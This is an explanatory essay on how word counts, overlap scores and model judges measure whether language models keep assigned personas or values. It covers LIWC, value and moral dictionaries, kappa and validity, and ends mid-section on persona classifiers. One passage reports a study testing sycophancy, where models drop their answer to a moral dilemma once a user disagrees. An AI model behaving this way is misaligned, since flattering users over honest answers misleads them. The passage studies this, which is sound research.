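# How well word counts and related automated measures test whether a language model keeps a persona or a set of values

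## What would it mean for a language model to keep a persona or a set of values?

A language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers can have it write as a cheerful tutor, a grieving patient or an assistant that puts honesty first, by giving it an instruction (a prompt) or training it further. Researchers want to know whether the text stays in character. They rarely have time to read thousands of replies, so they score them automatically. The oldest methods count words, and newer ones use trained classifiers or have a second language model grade the replies. How good a score is depends on what it is meant to measure.

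A language model might simulate a patient with social anxiety who avoids crowds, the kind of patient discussed in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). When a therapist asks about the weekend, the patient might reply, "My sister wanted me at the street festival, so I told her I had a cold," or, "My social anxiety? The crowd at the festival was enormous and I loved every minute."

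Almost any reader would accept the lie about the cold as in character and reject the delight in the crowd, even though the excuse contains neither "anxiety" nor "crowd" and the reply that breaks character contains both. Readers judge by what the sentences imply. This kind of failure is plausible, since Abdulhai and colleagues report that simulated patients tend to go from clinical depression to thriving after only a few turns.

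### Personas, traits and values

A persona is the character, traits or biography that a prompt or training assigns to a model. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, lists varied examples from published research, including "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", "Speak like Muhammad Ali" and a profile with the entries "Age: 73" and "Openness: Extremely High". A model given the first persona would break it by mentioning a third child of its own, but no single sentence can settle whether a model has kept to extremely high openness.

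Openness in that profile is one of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe how personalities differ. The five are openness to experience (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Some psychologists score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. People are usually scored with a questionnaire in which they rate statements about themselves. To give a language model a trait, researchers write a prompt that lists adjectives describing it. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) gives this example: "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic."

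Values are principles that guide what a person pursues when choices conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten that he thinks people in all cultures recognize: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so power is across from universalism. Value consistency is the agreement between the values a model is given or states and those its replies support. Replies are most informative when two values conflict, because the model then has to favor one over the other. If a model endorses all ten, we learn little about which values it would put first.

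### Four claims under one name

Researchers use "consistency" for at least four different claims: that a model's text fits the description it was given, that its statements within a conversation agree with one another, that its persona persists when the task changes, and that its account of itself matches what it does. "Persona consistency" normally covers the first two, but a model can achieve one without the other.

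Abdulhai and colleagues measure fit by giving a model judge (a language model that grades text against instructions) the persona and each line from a simulated speaker. The judge scores a line 1 if it is consistent with the persona and 0 if it is not, and the fit score is the average across lines. They measure contradiction by having the judge compare each line with every earlier line by the same speaker, without reference to the persona. A line that contradicts any earlier line scores 0.

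In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, averaged 0.992 on contradiction and 0.619 on fit. If the judge was right, the model almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines strayed from the persona. A speaker who invented a new biography in the opening line and then stuck to it would produce this pattern. Another measure is meant to detect slower drift. The judge uses the conversation so far to answer set questions about the speaker, such as how comfortable they are in social settings, and compares its answers with those that follow from the persona. This measure would pick up the anxious patient's growing enthusiasm for parties even if no single line clearly contradicted the persona.

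Keeping a persona across different tasks is harder. Han, Kwon and Gratch gave a model identical personality prompts in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a museum fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The partner was always a second model without a personality prompt. A model judge then rated each conversation on the Big Five personality traits. Ratings for the "high" and "low" versions of a trait differed most in the small talk and the museum task, and less in the refund dispute and the conversation with someone in distress.

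Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. The most detailed test of whether a model's self-described personality matches its conduct is *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 12 models filled in personality questionnaires and then performed tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that rewards and punishes risk. Another task tested for sycophancy by checking whether a model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma once a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

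Prompting the models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are old by 2026 standards. The largest Qwen model did match the human pattern better than chance.

A fair objection to this test is that a model whose traits do not match its behaviour as they do in people has failed to resemble people, but has not necessarily contradicted its own words. For example, agreeableness questionnaires have no item about changing one's mind on a moral dilemma. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) largely addresses this objection by deriving its scenarios from the questionnaire statements themselves, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. Even then, some mismatches are reasonable. A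 model may report that it recommends putting the other person's perspective first, then advise against doing so when that person's opinion is harmful, as most sensible people would.

The gap looks smaller for values, at least in one comparison. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives models scenarios built on Schwartz's ten values and asks for the action that best reflects a given value. Performance fell when models were instead told to play someone who holds the value and act accordingly, with the largest drop, 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

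### Variation between situations

Research in personality psychology shows that a person's behavior also varies a great deal. The weaker personality that Han, Kwon and Gratch found in the refund dispute may therefore not be a failure of consistency, though it looks like one.

Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which participants rated, several times a day for a few weeks, how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were being at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical participant varied more from one occasion to the next than participants differed from each other on average. Earlier research had found that people's behaviour in one situation correlated with their behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. But when Fleeson correlated participants' average ratings for one week with their averages for another, the correlations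 were typically around 0.9.

"Whole Trait Theory" (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) builds on these results. In this theory, a trait has a descriptive side, the distribution of a person's momentary states, and an explanatory side, the mental processes that produce those states in response to situations. An extravert's distribution centres on the sociable end of the scale but includes quiet moments.

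Psychologists use the intraclass correlation to measure how much a person's behavior varies between occasions. It is the share of all variation that lies between people, so a value of 1 would mean that each person behaves the same way on every occasion. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites values from 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary Big Five states. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), research on personas in language technology implicitly assumes a value near 1.

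If a model is meant to imitate people, a perfect consistency score could mean that it imitates them poorly. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that fixed personas made each simulated person behave almost identically in every situation, while real people vary far more. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective.

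Keeping a persona still limits how much a model's behavior can vary. Fleeson's weekly averages barely changed, and a persona with no stable average over many situations would fail on his account too. Biographical facts should not vary at all, so a mother of two has two children both in the seminar and at the party. Values that a developer wants in every setting, such as honesty, also leave little room for variation. There is so far little evidence that a model's variation is human-like adaptation. Han, Kwon and Gratch paired models with models, so their experiment cannot show whether people would shift in the same way across the four tasks. Harry and Feng built an alternative in which the situation first selects an identity, such as parent or employee, for the model to act out. It came closer to real variation on all five traits they tested. But all the systems they tested, including this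 one, reproduced at most a trace of how particular individuals respond to particular situations.

### Reliability and chance agreement

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. Repeating it can mean scoring the same reply twice, asking several questions about the same trait, or giving the same replies to two raters. Raters often agree by chance, so any calculation of their agreement should correct for that.

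Suppose a person and a program each label 100 replies as consistent or inconsistent with a persona, and each calls 90 of them consistent. They agree that 82 are consistent and that 2 are inconsistent, which makes 84% agreement. Two raters who handed out their labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

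Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here the raters agreed on 84% of the replies and chance agreement was 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had called half of the replies consistent, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. A program that labels every reply "consistent" without reading it would agree with the person on 90 of the 100 replies but have a kappa of 0. Most replies in most studies fit the persona, so raw percentage agreement makes raters and programs look more reliable than they are.

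Abdulhai and colleagues report both raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. For contradictions in casual conversation, their model judge agreed with people 94.32% of the time, and kappa was 0.470. For the question-based measure in the same setting, the table lists 49.60% agreement and a kappa of 0.504. Kappa can never exceed raw agreement on the same labels, so the table's two columns presumably rest on different sets of ratings.

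### Validity

A program that measured the patient's social anxiety by counting the word "crowd" would be perfectly reliable, because it would return the same count on every run. But it would give 0 to the excuse about the cold and 1 to the enthusiastic account of the festival, when the excuse should score higher.

The program lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property in its name. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of it. One is coverage, or content validity. A social anxiety scale with questions only about parties, for example, misses people who dread the telephone. Another is prediction of something outside the test, so an extraversion score should predict, for instance, how much the persona talks in a new conversation. The questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion* were fairly reliable, with answers varying less in instruction-tuned models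 than in their untuned versions on five of six traits, but they predicted behaviour poorly.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property. The result can depend on which other measure is used. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' self-reports on one trait close to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings of the same text samples. A researcher who used only the model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire was valid. A measure has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of different properties. If a score called extraversion rises as much when the prompt asks for an agreeable persona as when it asks for an extraverted one, it probably measures general pleasantness.

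External validity is whether a finding holds beyond the conditions of the study. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) recommends comparing several natural ways of conveying the same persona to a model, since a result that appears with only one of them may be an artefact of the wording. A study can't test external validity unless it states what the persona is for and whom it represents, and many don't. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published between January 2023 and April 2025. They found that 44% pursued broad personalization, while 16% had a task in a specific domain such as healthcare, and that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population".

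According to *Whose Personae?* (2025), 60% of the studies used fully constructed interactions unlikely to resemble how people use language models, and 65% did not discuss in their main text whether their personas were representative of anyone. The review covered leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for the word "persona", so it will have missed preprints and studies that use other terms.

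## How do lexical measures turn text into a score?

Lexical measures score a text by which words occur in it, regardless of what the sentences mean. A crude example would be counting the word "crowd" to measure social anxiety. Researchers use lists of dozens or thousands of words, or take the words from the persona itself, but the arithmetic is hardly more complicated.

### Counting words from a dictionary

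In this field, a dictionary is a fixed list that assigns words to psychological categories. Suppose a small dictionary has one category, sociability, with the entries "party", "friend\*" and "talk\*". The asterisk marks a stem, so "talk\*" matches "talks", "talked" and "talkative". A model with an extraverted persona replies, "I spent Saturday with two old friends, and we talked about their garden until it was far too dark outside."

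A program splits the reply into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks, and looks up each one. It finds two matches, "friends" and "talked", among 20 words. It then divides by the length of the reply:

score = 100 × category words / all words = 100 × 2 / 20 = 10 per 100 words

This division, called length normalisation, is needed because longer replies contain more words of every kind. A 40-word reply with three sociability words has a higher count than the reply about the garden but a lower rate, 7.5 per 100 words.

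Rates are unstable when replies are short. A single stray match in a 20-word reply adds 5 points. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring many replies together, but then they have to decide whether to average the replies' rates or pool the words first. Both methods are defensible, but they can give very different results. Suppose a model gives a five-word reply with one category word and a 95-word reply with none. The rates are 20 and 0, which average 10. Pooling the words gives one match in 100 words, a rate of 1.

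### LIWC

The best-known program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed. Its 2015 dictionary sorts almost 6,400 words, stems and emoticons into categories that include pronouns, verbs, family, religion and sadness. One word can belong to several categories. For example, "cried" counts towards sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and a focus on the past. Two scores may therefore rise together only because their categories share words.

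According to the manual for the 2015 version, the developers collected candidate words from sources such as thesauruses and questionnaires, and small groups of judges decided which words belonged in each category. The developers then dropped words that people rarely used or that did not fit statistically with the rest of their category. A category such as sadness therefore starts from a few people's judgment about which words express it.

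The main statistic is internal consistency, the extent to which the words in a category tend to occur in the same texts. Psychologists usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which they designed for questionnaires. In its standardized form, for k words whose average correlation with one another is r, the formula is:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula is poorly suited to word counts. A good questionnaire asks about the same thing several times, but someone who has just written "sad" has little reason to add "unhappy". The LIWC manual therefore reports a raw and a corrected alpha for each category. For positive emotion, the raw alpha is 0.23, which would be very low for a questionnaire, and the corrected alpha is 0.64. The correction uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how consistent the test would be if it were six times as long.

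A long list can have a high alpha even if its words are barely related. With an average correlation of 0.05 between words, ten words give an alpha of 0.34 and a hundred give 0.84. Words may also occur together because they share a topic. "Nurse", "ward" and "surgery" would make a very consistent category, but it would not measure compassion.

High consistency therefore doesn't prove construct validity, and few independent studies have checked LIWC's validity. Hunter and Grant observe in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective* that almost all direct evaluations of LIWC come from its creators and proponents.

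### Dictionaries of values and morals

LIWC has no categories for most of Schwartz's ten values. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) covers all ten with 1,068 English words, each assigned to one value.

The team started with 3,749 words from an existing map of value terms and their synonyms, 271 words from Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words in a Google collection of web text. At least two experts sorted each word. The team dropped a word if both thought it irrelevant to values or if they could not agree on which value it represented. That left 2,570 words.

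The team then ran a factor analysis to find groups of these words whose frequencies rise and fall together. They used half of each of four collections of text: fiction, personal blogs, political blogs, and essays about the writers' values and everyday behavior. A word stayed in the dictionary if it grouped with other words for its value in at least two collections. The final lists run from 85 words for security to 140 for self-direction. No word appears on two lists, so two values cannot correlate just because they share vocabulary, as LIWC categories can.

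Schwartz's theory is about priorities among values, so Ponizovskiy and colleagues take the rate for each value and subtract the rate for all value words combined. Suppose a 100-word reply contains one power word, three benevolence words and no other value words. Power scores 1 − 4 = −3 and benevolence scores 3 − 4 = −1. If the reply had six benevolence words, power would score 1 − 7 = −6, although the number of power words is the same. This adjustment is useful for measuring which values someone puts first. But a model with a power-loving persona would score lower on power whenever it also used benevolence words, and a researcher who looked only at the power score might think it had dropped the persona.

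Internal consistency averaged 0.94 on text that the team had not used to choose the words. They computed it from whether each word appeared in a text, and the lists are long, so the figure is less impressive than it would be for a short questionnaire. Stability over time was lower. Among 1,235 people who blogged in both 2003 and 2004, a value's counts in the two years correlated at 0.52 on average. After the subtraction, the average fell to 0.32, with power lowest at 0.16 and tradition highest at 0.63.

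Tradition may be so stable because people who write about religion go on writing about it. Its score correlated at 0.79 with LIWC's religion category. Ponizovskiy and colleagues predicted this correlation and take it as a sign of convergent validity. However, it also suggests that the tradition score is largely a count of religious words, so a model that defended old customs without mentioning God might score low. The two dictionaries probably share some of those words too, which would make the correlation weaker evidence of validity. Researchers now also apply value dictionaries to language models, as Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) did with text from ChatGPT in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*

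The Moral Foundations Dictionary rests on a different theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) counted words for each foundation in religious sermons, using words they had picked by hand from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. The dictionary has one list of words for upholding each foundation and another for violating it, so a researcher can count "loyal" and "traitor" separately, whereas the Personal Values Dictionary mixes positive and negative words for the same value.

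Hand-picked words are easy to question. In a 2012 post on the website The Righteous Mind, Haidt compared how often Democrats and Republicans used certain moral words. He first chose "respect" to represent authority and found that Democrats used it more, contrary to his theory. After a commenter objected, Haidt replaced it with "obedience", which he said had fewer uses unrelated to authority. He was open about the change and his reason was good, but a conclusion about two political parties had depended on one word.

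Later versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary have more words. Version 2.0 has about 210 words per list, up from about 32, according to Provalis Research, a company that sells text-analysis software. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, a Psychonomic Society paper, describes another version, built by having ordinary readers highlight moral content in texts. Each of its 3,270 words has a weight for each foundation, equal to the number of times readers highlighted the word for that foundation divided by the number of times they saw it. A word that readers saw 50 times and highlighted 10 times for care would have a weight of 0.2 for care. These weights improve on a list where every word is either in or out, because few words are moral every time someone uses them.

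### Words shared with the persona

Overlap scores take their words from the persona description instead of a dictionary. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) describes two such scores, Persona-F1 and persona coverage.

For Persona-F1, a program first removes stop words, which are common words such as "the", "my" and "with". It then compares the remaining content words of the reply with those of the persona:

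precision = shared words / content words in the reply

recall = shared words / content words in the persona

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The persona "I am a nurse and I love hiking with my dogs" has four content words: "nurse", "love", "hiking" and "dogs". If the model replies, "My dogs spent Sunday hiking with me by the lake", its reply has five: "dogs", "spent", "Sunday", "hiking" and "lake". They share two words, "hiking" and "dogs", so precision is 2/5 = 0.40, recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

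The program compares sets of words, so a model that mentions its dogs three times doesn't score higher than if it had mentioned them once. In a dictionary count, every repetition adds to the score.

F1 can also be written as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of content words in the reply and the persona, so it falls when either text gets longer without adding shared words. If the reply said more about the lake and grew to 15 content words, still sharing only two, F1 would fall from 0.44 to 4/19, or 0.21. If the persona instead had 40 content words, a reply with five would score only 10/45, or 0.22, even if all five came from the persona. A Persona-F1 of about 0.2 could therefore come from a long reply that shares few words with a short persona, or from a short reply taken entirely from a long persona.

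Persona coverage gives more weight to rare words, on the reasoning that a reply about falconry is better evidence of a falconer persona than a reply containing "love" is of a loving one. The weight is the inverse document frequency, or IDF. A simple version of the score is:

coverage = the sum of IDF(w) over all shared words w

IDF(w) = log(N / n)

Here N is the number of texts in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word w. Suppose the collection has 1,000 personas, of which 100 mention "dogs" and one mentions "falconry". With base-10 logarithms, "dogs" has a weight of 1 and "falconry" a weight of 3.

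Implementations can differ in whether they sum the weights or average them, and the choice can reverse a ranking. A reply that shares both "dogs" and "falconry" with the persona has a sum of 4 and an average of 2. A reply that shares only "falconry" scores 3 either way. Averaging therefore ranks the first reply lower, even though it reflects more of the persona. Chen and colleagues complain that results are hard to compare because studies prepare their data and implement their metrics differently.

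Of the 17 dialogue systems that Chen and colleagues review, three have both overlap scores. They classify these scores as measures of how much of the persona appears in a reply, and treat consistency with the persona separately. They also note that not every reply should be personal. For example, if the nurse is asked for the capital of France, the right reply is "Paris", which scores 0.

Even when a persona is relevant, some overlap would occur without it. In *AUTOPAL*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a companion chatbot that adapts its persona to someone seeking emotional support, and used coverage as one measure of personalization. BlenderBot, an older dialogue model, scored 2.811 on coverage with the adapted persona and 2.771 with no persona. Presumably people discussing the same troubles use many of the same words. Without the second figure, a reader might credit the persona with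 the whole 2.811.

### The assumptions behind counting

Anyone who treats these scores as evidence about a persona or a value must assume that frequency shows importance. Ponizovskiy and colleagues explicitly assume that people refer more often to the values they care about more. They expect someone who values security to use both "safe" and "dangerous" more than other people do, and they count both words the same way.

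That is plausible for a person who chooses what to blog about. A chatbot rarely chooses its subject, since a user can keep asking it about danger, and it can also repeat value words from its prompt. Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that personal diaries are more likely to refer to values than warehouse logbooks are, and a chatbot's replies about a refund are probably more like the logbook.

Adding up matches also assumes that each word contributes the same amount regardless of the words around it. "I want power" and "I never wanted power" each count as one mention of power. In a preliminary test on their essays, Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted for words such as "not", "very" and "but", and the average correlation with the writers' questionnaire answers fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. Negation may not be the main source of error when people write about their own values, or the adjustment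 may have been too crude to help.

A third assumption is that a word means the same thing in every context. The Personal Values Dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, but in a play the word can also mean a section of the script. The dictionary's makers think its list is long enough that such errors should usually have little effect on the score. This argument is more convincing for a year of blog posts than for one chatbot reply, where "act" may be the only match.

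The list also has to cover the ways people express the property. An early lexicon for Schwartz's values had three words for each value, and the Personal Values Dictionary has about a hundred, so it must catch many references that the older one missed. But a list of anxiety words, however long, would probably miss the anxious patient's excuse about the cold, because people often express traits and values through their actions, which they can describe in ordinary words.

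### What counting is good for

Counting words takes little computing power, so a researcher can compare thousands of conversations from dozens of models on an ordinary computer. Ponizovskiy and colleagues worked with almost 526 million words by more than 182,000 people, far more than a team of human raters could practically read.

A word count is also exactly repeatable, provided the dictionary and the rules for splitting text into words stay the same. Researchers who use a commercial language model as a judge cannot count on getting the same result next year, because the company may change the model or withdraw it.

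Perhaps the greatest advantage is that anyone can trace a result to particular words. If a model's self-direction score doubles, a researcher can list the matches, find that most are "act" in a conversation about theatre, delete that word from the dictionary and run the count again. Ponizovskiy and colleagues recommend checking the dictionary for such words before using it, and they have put theirs online. LIWC is a partial exception. Most of its scores are simple percentages, but the 2015 version also has four summary scores, including one for authenticity, that are not transparent, according to its manual.

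## What do word counts reveal about personality?

Psychologists first used word counts to study people, and researchers have since applied the same dictionaries to language models. How we should interpret the results for models depends on how well the method works for people.

### Human writers

For *Linguistic Styles* (1999), the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King collected essays in which 1,203 psychology students wrote down whatever came into their heads, and measured the students' personalities with questionnaires. Students who scored higher on neuroticism used more negative emotion words, according to *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024). Researchers still use an extended version of the collection, known as Essays.

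Links like this one are real but weak. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples with a total of 85,724 people and correlated 52 LIWC categories with the Big Five. When people described their own personalities, the best single category for each trait correlated with it at only 0.08 to 0.14. The strongest of these correlations, reported in the paper's supplement, was for anger words, which agreeable people use slightly less often (−0.14). If both quantities follow a bell curve, a researcher who guesses that everyone who uses fewer anger words than the median is more agreeable than the median will be right for fewer than 55 people in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

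Words with an obvious link to a trait predict it no better than words without one. Emotional stability, for example, correlates at −0.09 with anxiety words such as "nervous" and "afraid", and at −0.10 with "I". All 52 word categories combined did somewhat better, explaining 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits on average, which is equivalent to a single correlation of about 0.23. Another meta-analysis, *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?*, found correlations between 0.26 and 0.30 for various indicators that computers extract from text.

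Word counts correlate much more strongly with observers' ratings of personality than with self-ratings. For observers' ratings, the strongest correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, and the 52 word categories explained 38.5% of the variance. These figures come from only five studies, but the contrast is large and suggests that word use is more closely related to the impression people make than to how they see themselves. For example, observers rated people as less open to experience if they swore more (−0.16) and as more open if they used more tentative words such as "maybe" (0.16), but both had almost no correlation with self-reported openness (0.02 and 0.01). Only 20 of the 260 combinations of trait and word category showed a correlation in both kinds of rating.

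The right one of these figures to use for a language model depends on the persona's purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to seem warm cares about the impression on users, which word counts measure moderately well. A simulated patient or survey respondent is supposed to write as real people with the trait do. Real people's word choice reveals little about their personality, so faithful simulations of an introvert and an extravert should have almost the same counts. The correlations were also mostly weaker in shorter texts, which makes the problem worse for chatbot replies because they are usually short.

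### Human writing after a model has edited it

Many people now have a language model polish their writing, which lets researchers see how a model changes the signs of personality already in a text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) took texts by people whose traits they knew independently of the texts, including 2,348 of the Essays. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite these texts with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

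They then trained classifiers on the original texts to predict, for instance, whether an author was high or low on a trait, and applied them to the rewrites. For personality, the average F1, computed here on predicted labels instead of shared words, fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing would have scored 0.514, so the classifiers lost almost 40% of their 0.144 advantage over chance, compared with 85% of their advantage when predicting the authors' age group.

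Part of this loss may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on unedited text, and they might have done better if trained on rewrites. Sourati and colleagues also compared word counts directly, which avoids the problem. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, from 0.190 before rewriting to 0.199 after. The link between moral concern for purity and religious words also remained. But rewriting reduced the difference between women's and men's use of negative emotion words, which women had used more, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. The link between openness and long words disappeared.

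Some of the reported losses are less convincing. Extraversion correlated with pronouns at 0.064 before rewriting and at 0.055 after. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are practically the same. For loyalty and words about friends, the correlation fell from 0.075 to 0.060. With more than 3,600 texts, a correlation of that size should still be significant, so the reported p-value of 0.08 may be a mistake. The losses also vary from study to study. *Secret Keepers*, an earlier paper by much the same team that used Llama 2 instead of Llama 3, lists the link between extraversion and social words as lost, but the later paper finds that it remains after rewriting.

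Rewriting also consistently shifted the classifiers' personality scores, making the writers appear more open, more agreeable and less extraverted than they were. The models seem to have a default style that scores as a particular personality. If a researcher gives a model an introverted persona and finds few social words, that style may be part of the reason. Comparing the persona with the same model playing the opposite persona, or no persona, is therefore safer than comparing it with human averages.

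### Stories by models with a personality

The best-known studies of word counts in models with an assigned personality date from 2023 and 2024. Most of their results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest model in any of them is GPT-4o, which is several generations behind current models. Their figures should not be taken to describe today's chatbots, but the difficulties in interpreting them remain.

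In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assigned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas covering all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the Big Five traits. Each model played ten personas per combination, 320 in total, from simple prompts of the form "You are a character who is" followed by five adjectives. Each persona filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and then wrote an 800-word personal story, in which it was told not to mention its traits.

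The personas' questionnaire answers closely matched their prompts. GPT-4 personas with opposite levels of a trait differed by 4.22 to 6.30 standard deviations, depending on the trait, and GPT-3.5 personas by 1.56 to 7.81. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But the questionnaire is an easy test, because a persona described as extroverted needs to know little more than what "extroverted" means to answer that it is talkative.

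Writing a story is a harder test. Jiang and colleagues used LIWC to find word categories whose rates differed between stories by personas high and low on a trait. They did the same with people's writing in the Essays dataset, where they found 135 links between word categories and the five traits. GPT-4 reproduced 66 of these links and GPT-3.5 reproduced 42. GPT-3.5 matched people on 16 of 18 links for extraversion but on 1 of 31 for conscientiousness. Its neurotic personas also used fewer sad words than its emotionally stable ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

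A model can reproduce a link between personality and word use that people show, but at the wrong strength. This table compares some correlations in GPT-4's stories with those for the closest LIWC categories in the meta-analysis of human writing.

| Trait and words | People, self-reported traits (Koutsoumpis and colleagues) | GPT-4 personas (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, positive words | 0.10 | 0.46 |
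| Extraversion, positive words | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness, achievement words | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness, work words | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Openness, long words | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Openness, insight words | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The correlations for GPT-4 are roughly two and a half to six times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, because Jiang and colleagues list mainly the correlations that stood out. Their personas were also at opposite extremes, which makes them easier to tell apart than most people, who are near the middle.

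Comparing extremes can explain only a small part of the gap, though. Negative emotion words correlate with agreeableness at −0.10 in people and at −0.66 in GPT-3.5's stories. If psychologists compared only people two standard deviations above the average in agreeableness with people two standard deviations below it, the correlation would strengthen from −0.10 to about −0.20, assuming a linear relationship. To reach −0.66, they would need people almost nine standard deviations from the average, and no such people exist.

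One explanation is that the models exaggerate personality. Jiang and colleagues suspect this, and suggest that people's personalities are more finely grained than the models' versions. Another explanation is that the stories lack the other differences, such as age, mood and habit, that obscure personality in human writing. Both are probably true. The second fits Sourati and colleagues' finding that texts became more alike in complexity after a model rewrote them, and Harry and Feng's more recent finding that personas behave almost identically in every situation.

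There is little direct evidence that the characters are caricatures. The sample stories do rely on stock settings, such as the opening of a modern art exhibit for the persona that is open to experience, and one reader called a story somewhat exaggerated. But readers rated GPT-4's stories 3.96 out of 5 for believability on average, which would be unlikely if the characters were grossly exaggerated.

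Despite the instruction to avoid them, trait words such as "introverted" or "neurotic" appeared in 96.56% of GPT-3.5's stories and 31.87% of GPT-4's. Jiang and colleagues left these stories out when they chose a sample for human readers, but they don't mention doing the same for the LIWC analysis.

### What readers noticed

Five people read each of 32 of GPT-4's stories, one for each combination of traits, and rated its author on the Big Five from 1 to 5. Their majority vote was correct about extraversion for 84% of the stories, agreeableness for 69%, conscientiousness and neuroticism for 59% each, and openness for 53%. With only 32 stories, the last three results could easily be luck.

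Individual readers did worse, and for neuroticism they were right only 41% of the time. Jiang and colleagues put chance at 50%, but a rating of 3 counted as neutral and so presumably as wrong, in which case picking numbers at random would have been right 40% of the time. The readers also barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.11 for extraversion and between −0.03 and 0.04 for the other traits.

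When Jiang and colleagues told readers that a language model had written the stories, the majority's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% on extraversion and from 59% to 41% on neuroticism. Readers also rated the stories as less personal, at 3.99 out of 5 instead of 4.32.

When GPT-4 rated the same stories, it reached 97% on extraversion and between 56% and 69% on the other traits, where it did about as well as the human majority. It rated cohesion much less critically than people did, giving every story full marks, while people gave 4.23 on average.

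Word counts can detect a trait that readers mostly miss. GPT-4's neurotic personas showed 15 of the 27 links between neuroticism and vocabulary that Jiang and colleagues found in people, including more words for anxiety and sadness. Yet readers could hardly tell which stories came from neurotic personas. The LIWC analysis covered 320 stories, while each reader judged one at a time, and a difference in averages can be clear across hundreds of stories even when it is hard to see in any one of them. A developer who read only the LIWC results might expect users to notice a character's anxiety, when most probably wouldn't.

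### Creative and analytical agents

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) reported the most impressive separation in *LLM Agents in Interaction*. They gave GPT-3.5 two personas: a "creative" one that was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and an "analytical" one that was the opposite on all five traits. They treated each sampled response as the work of a separate agent, had the agents write personal stories, and counted words in 62 LIWC categories. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted category counts, to identify which persona had written each story. It was right for 98.5% of the stories it had not trained on.

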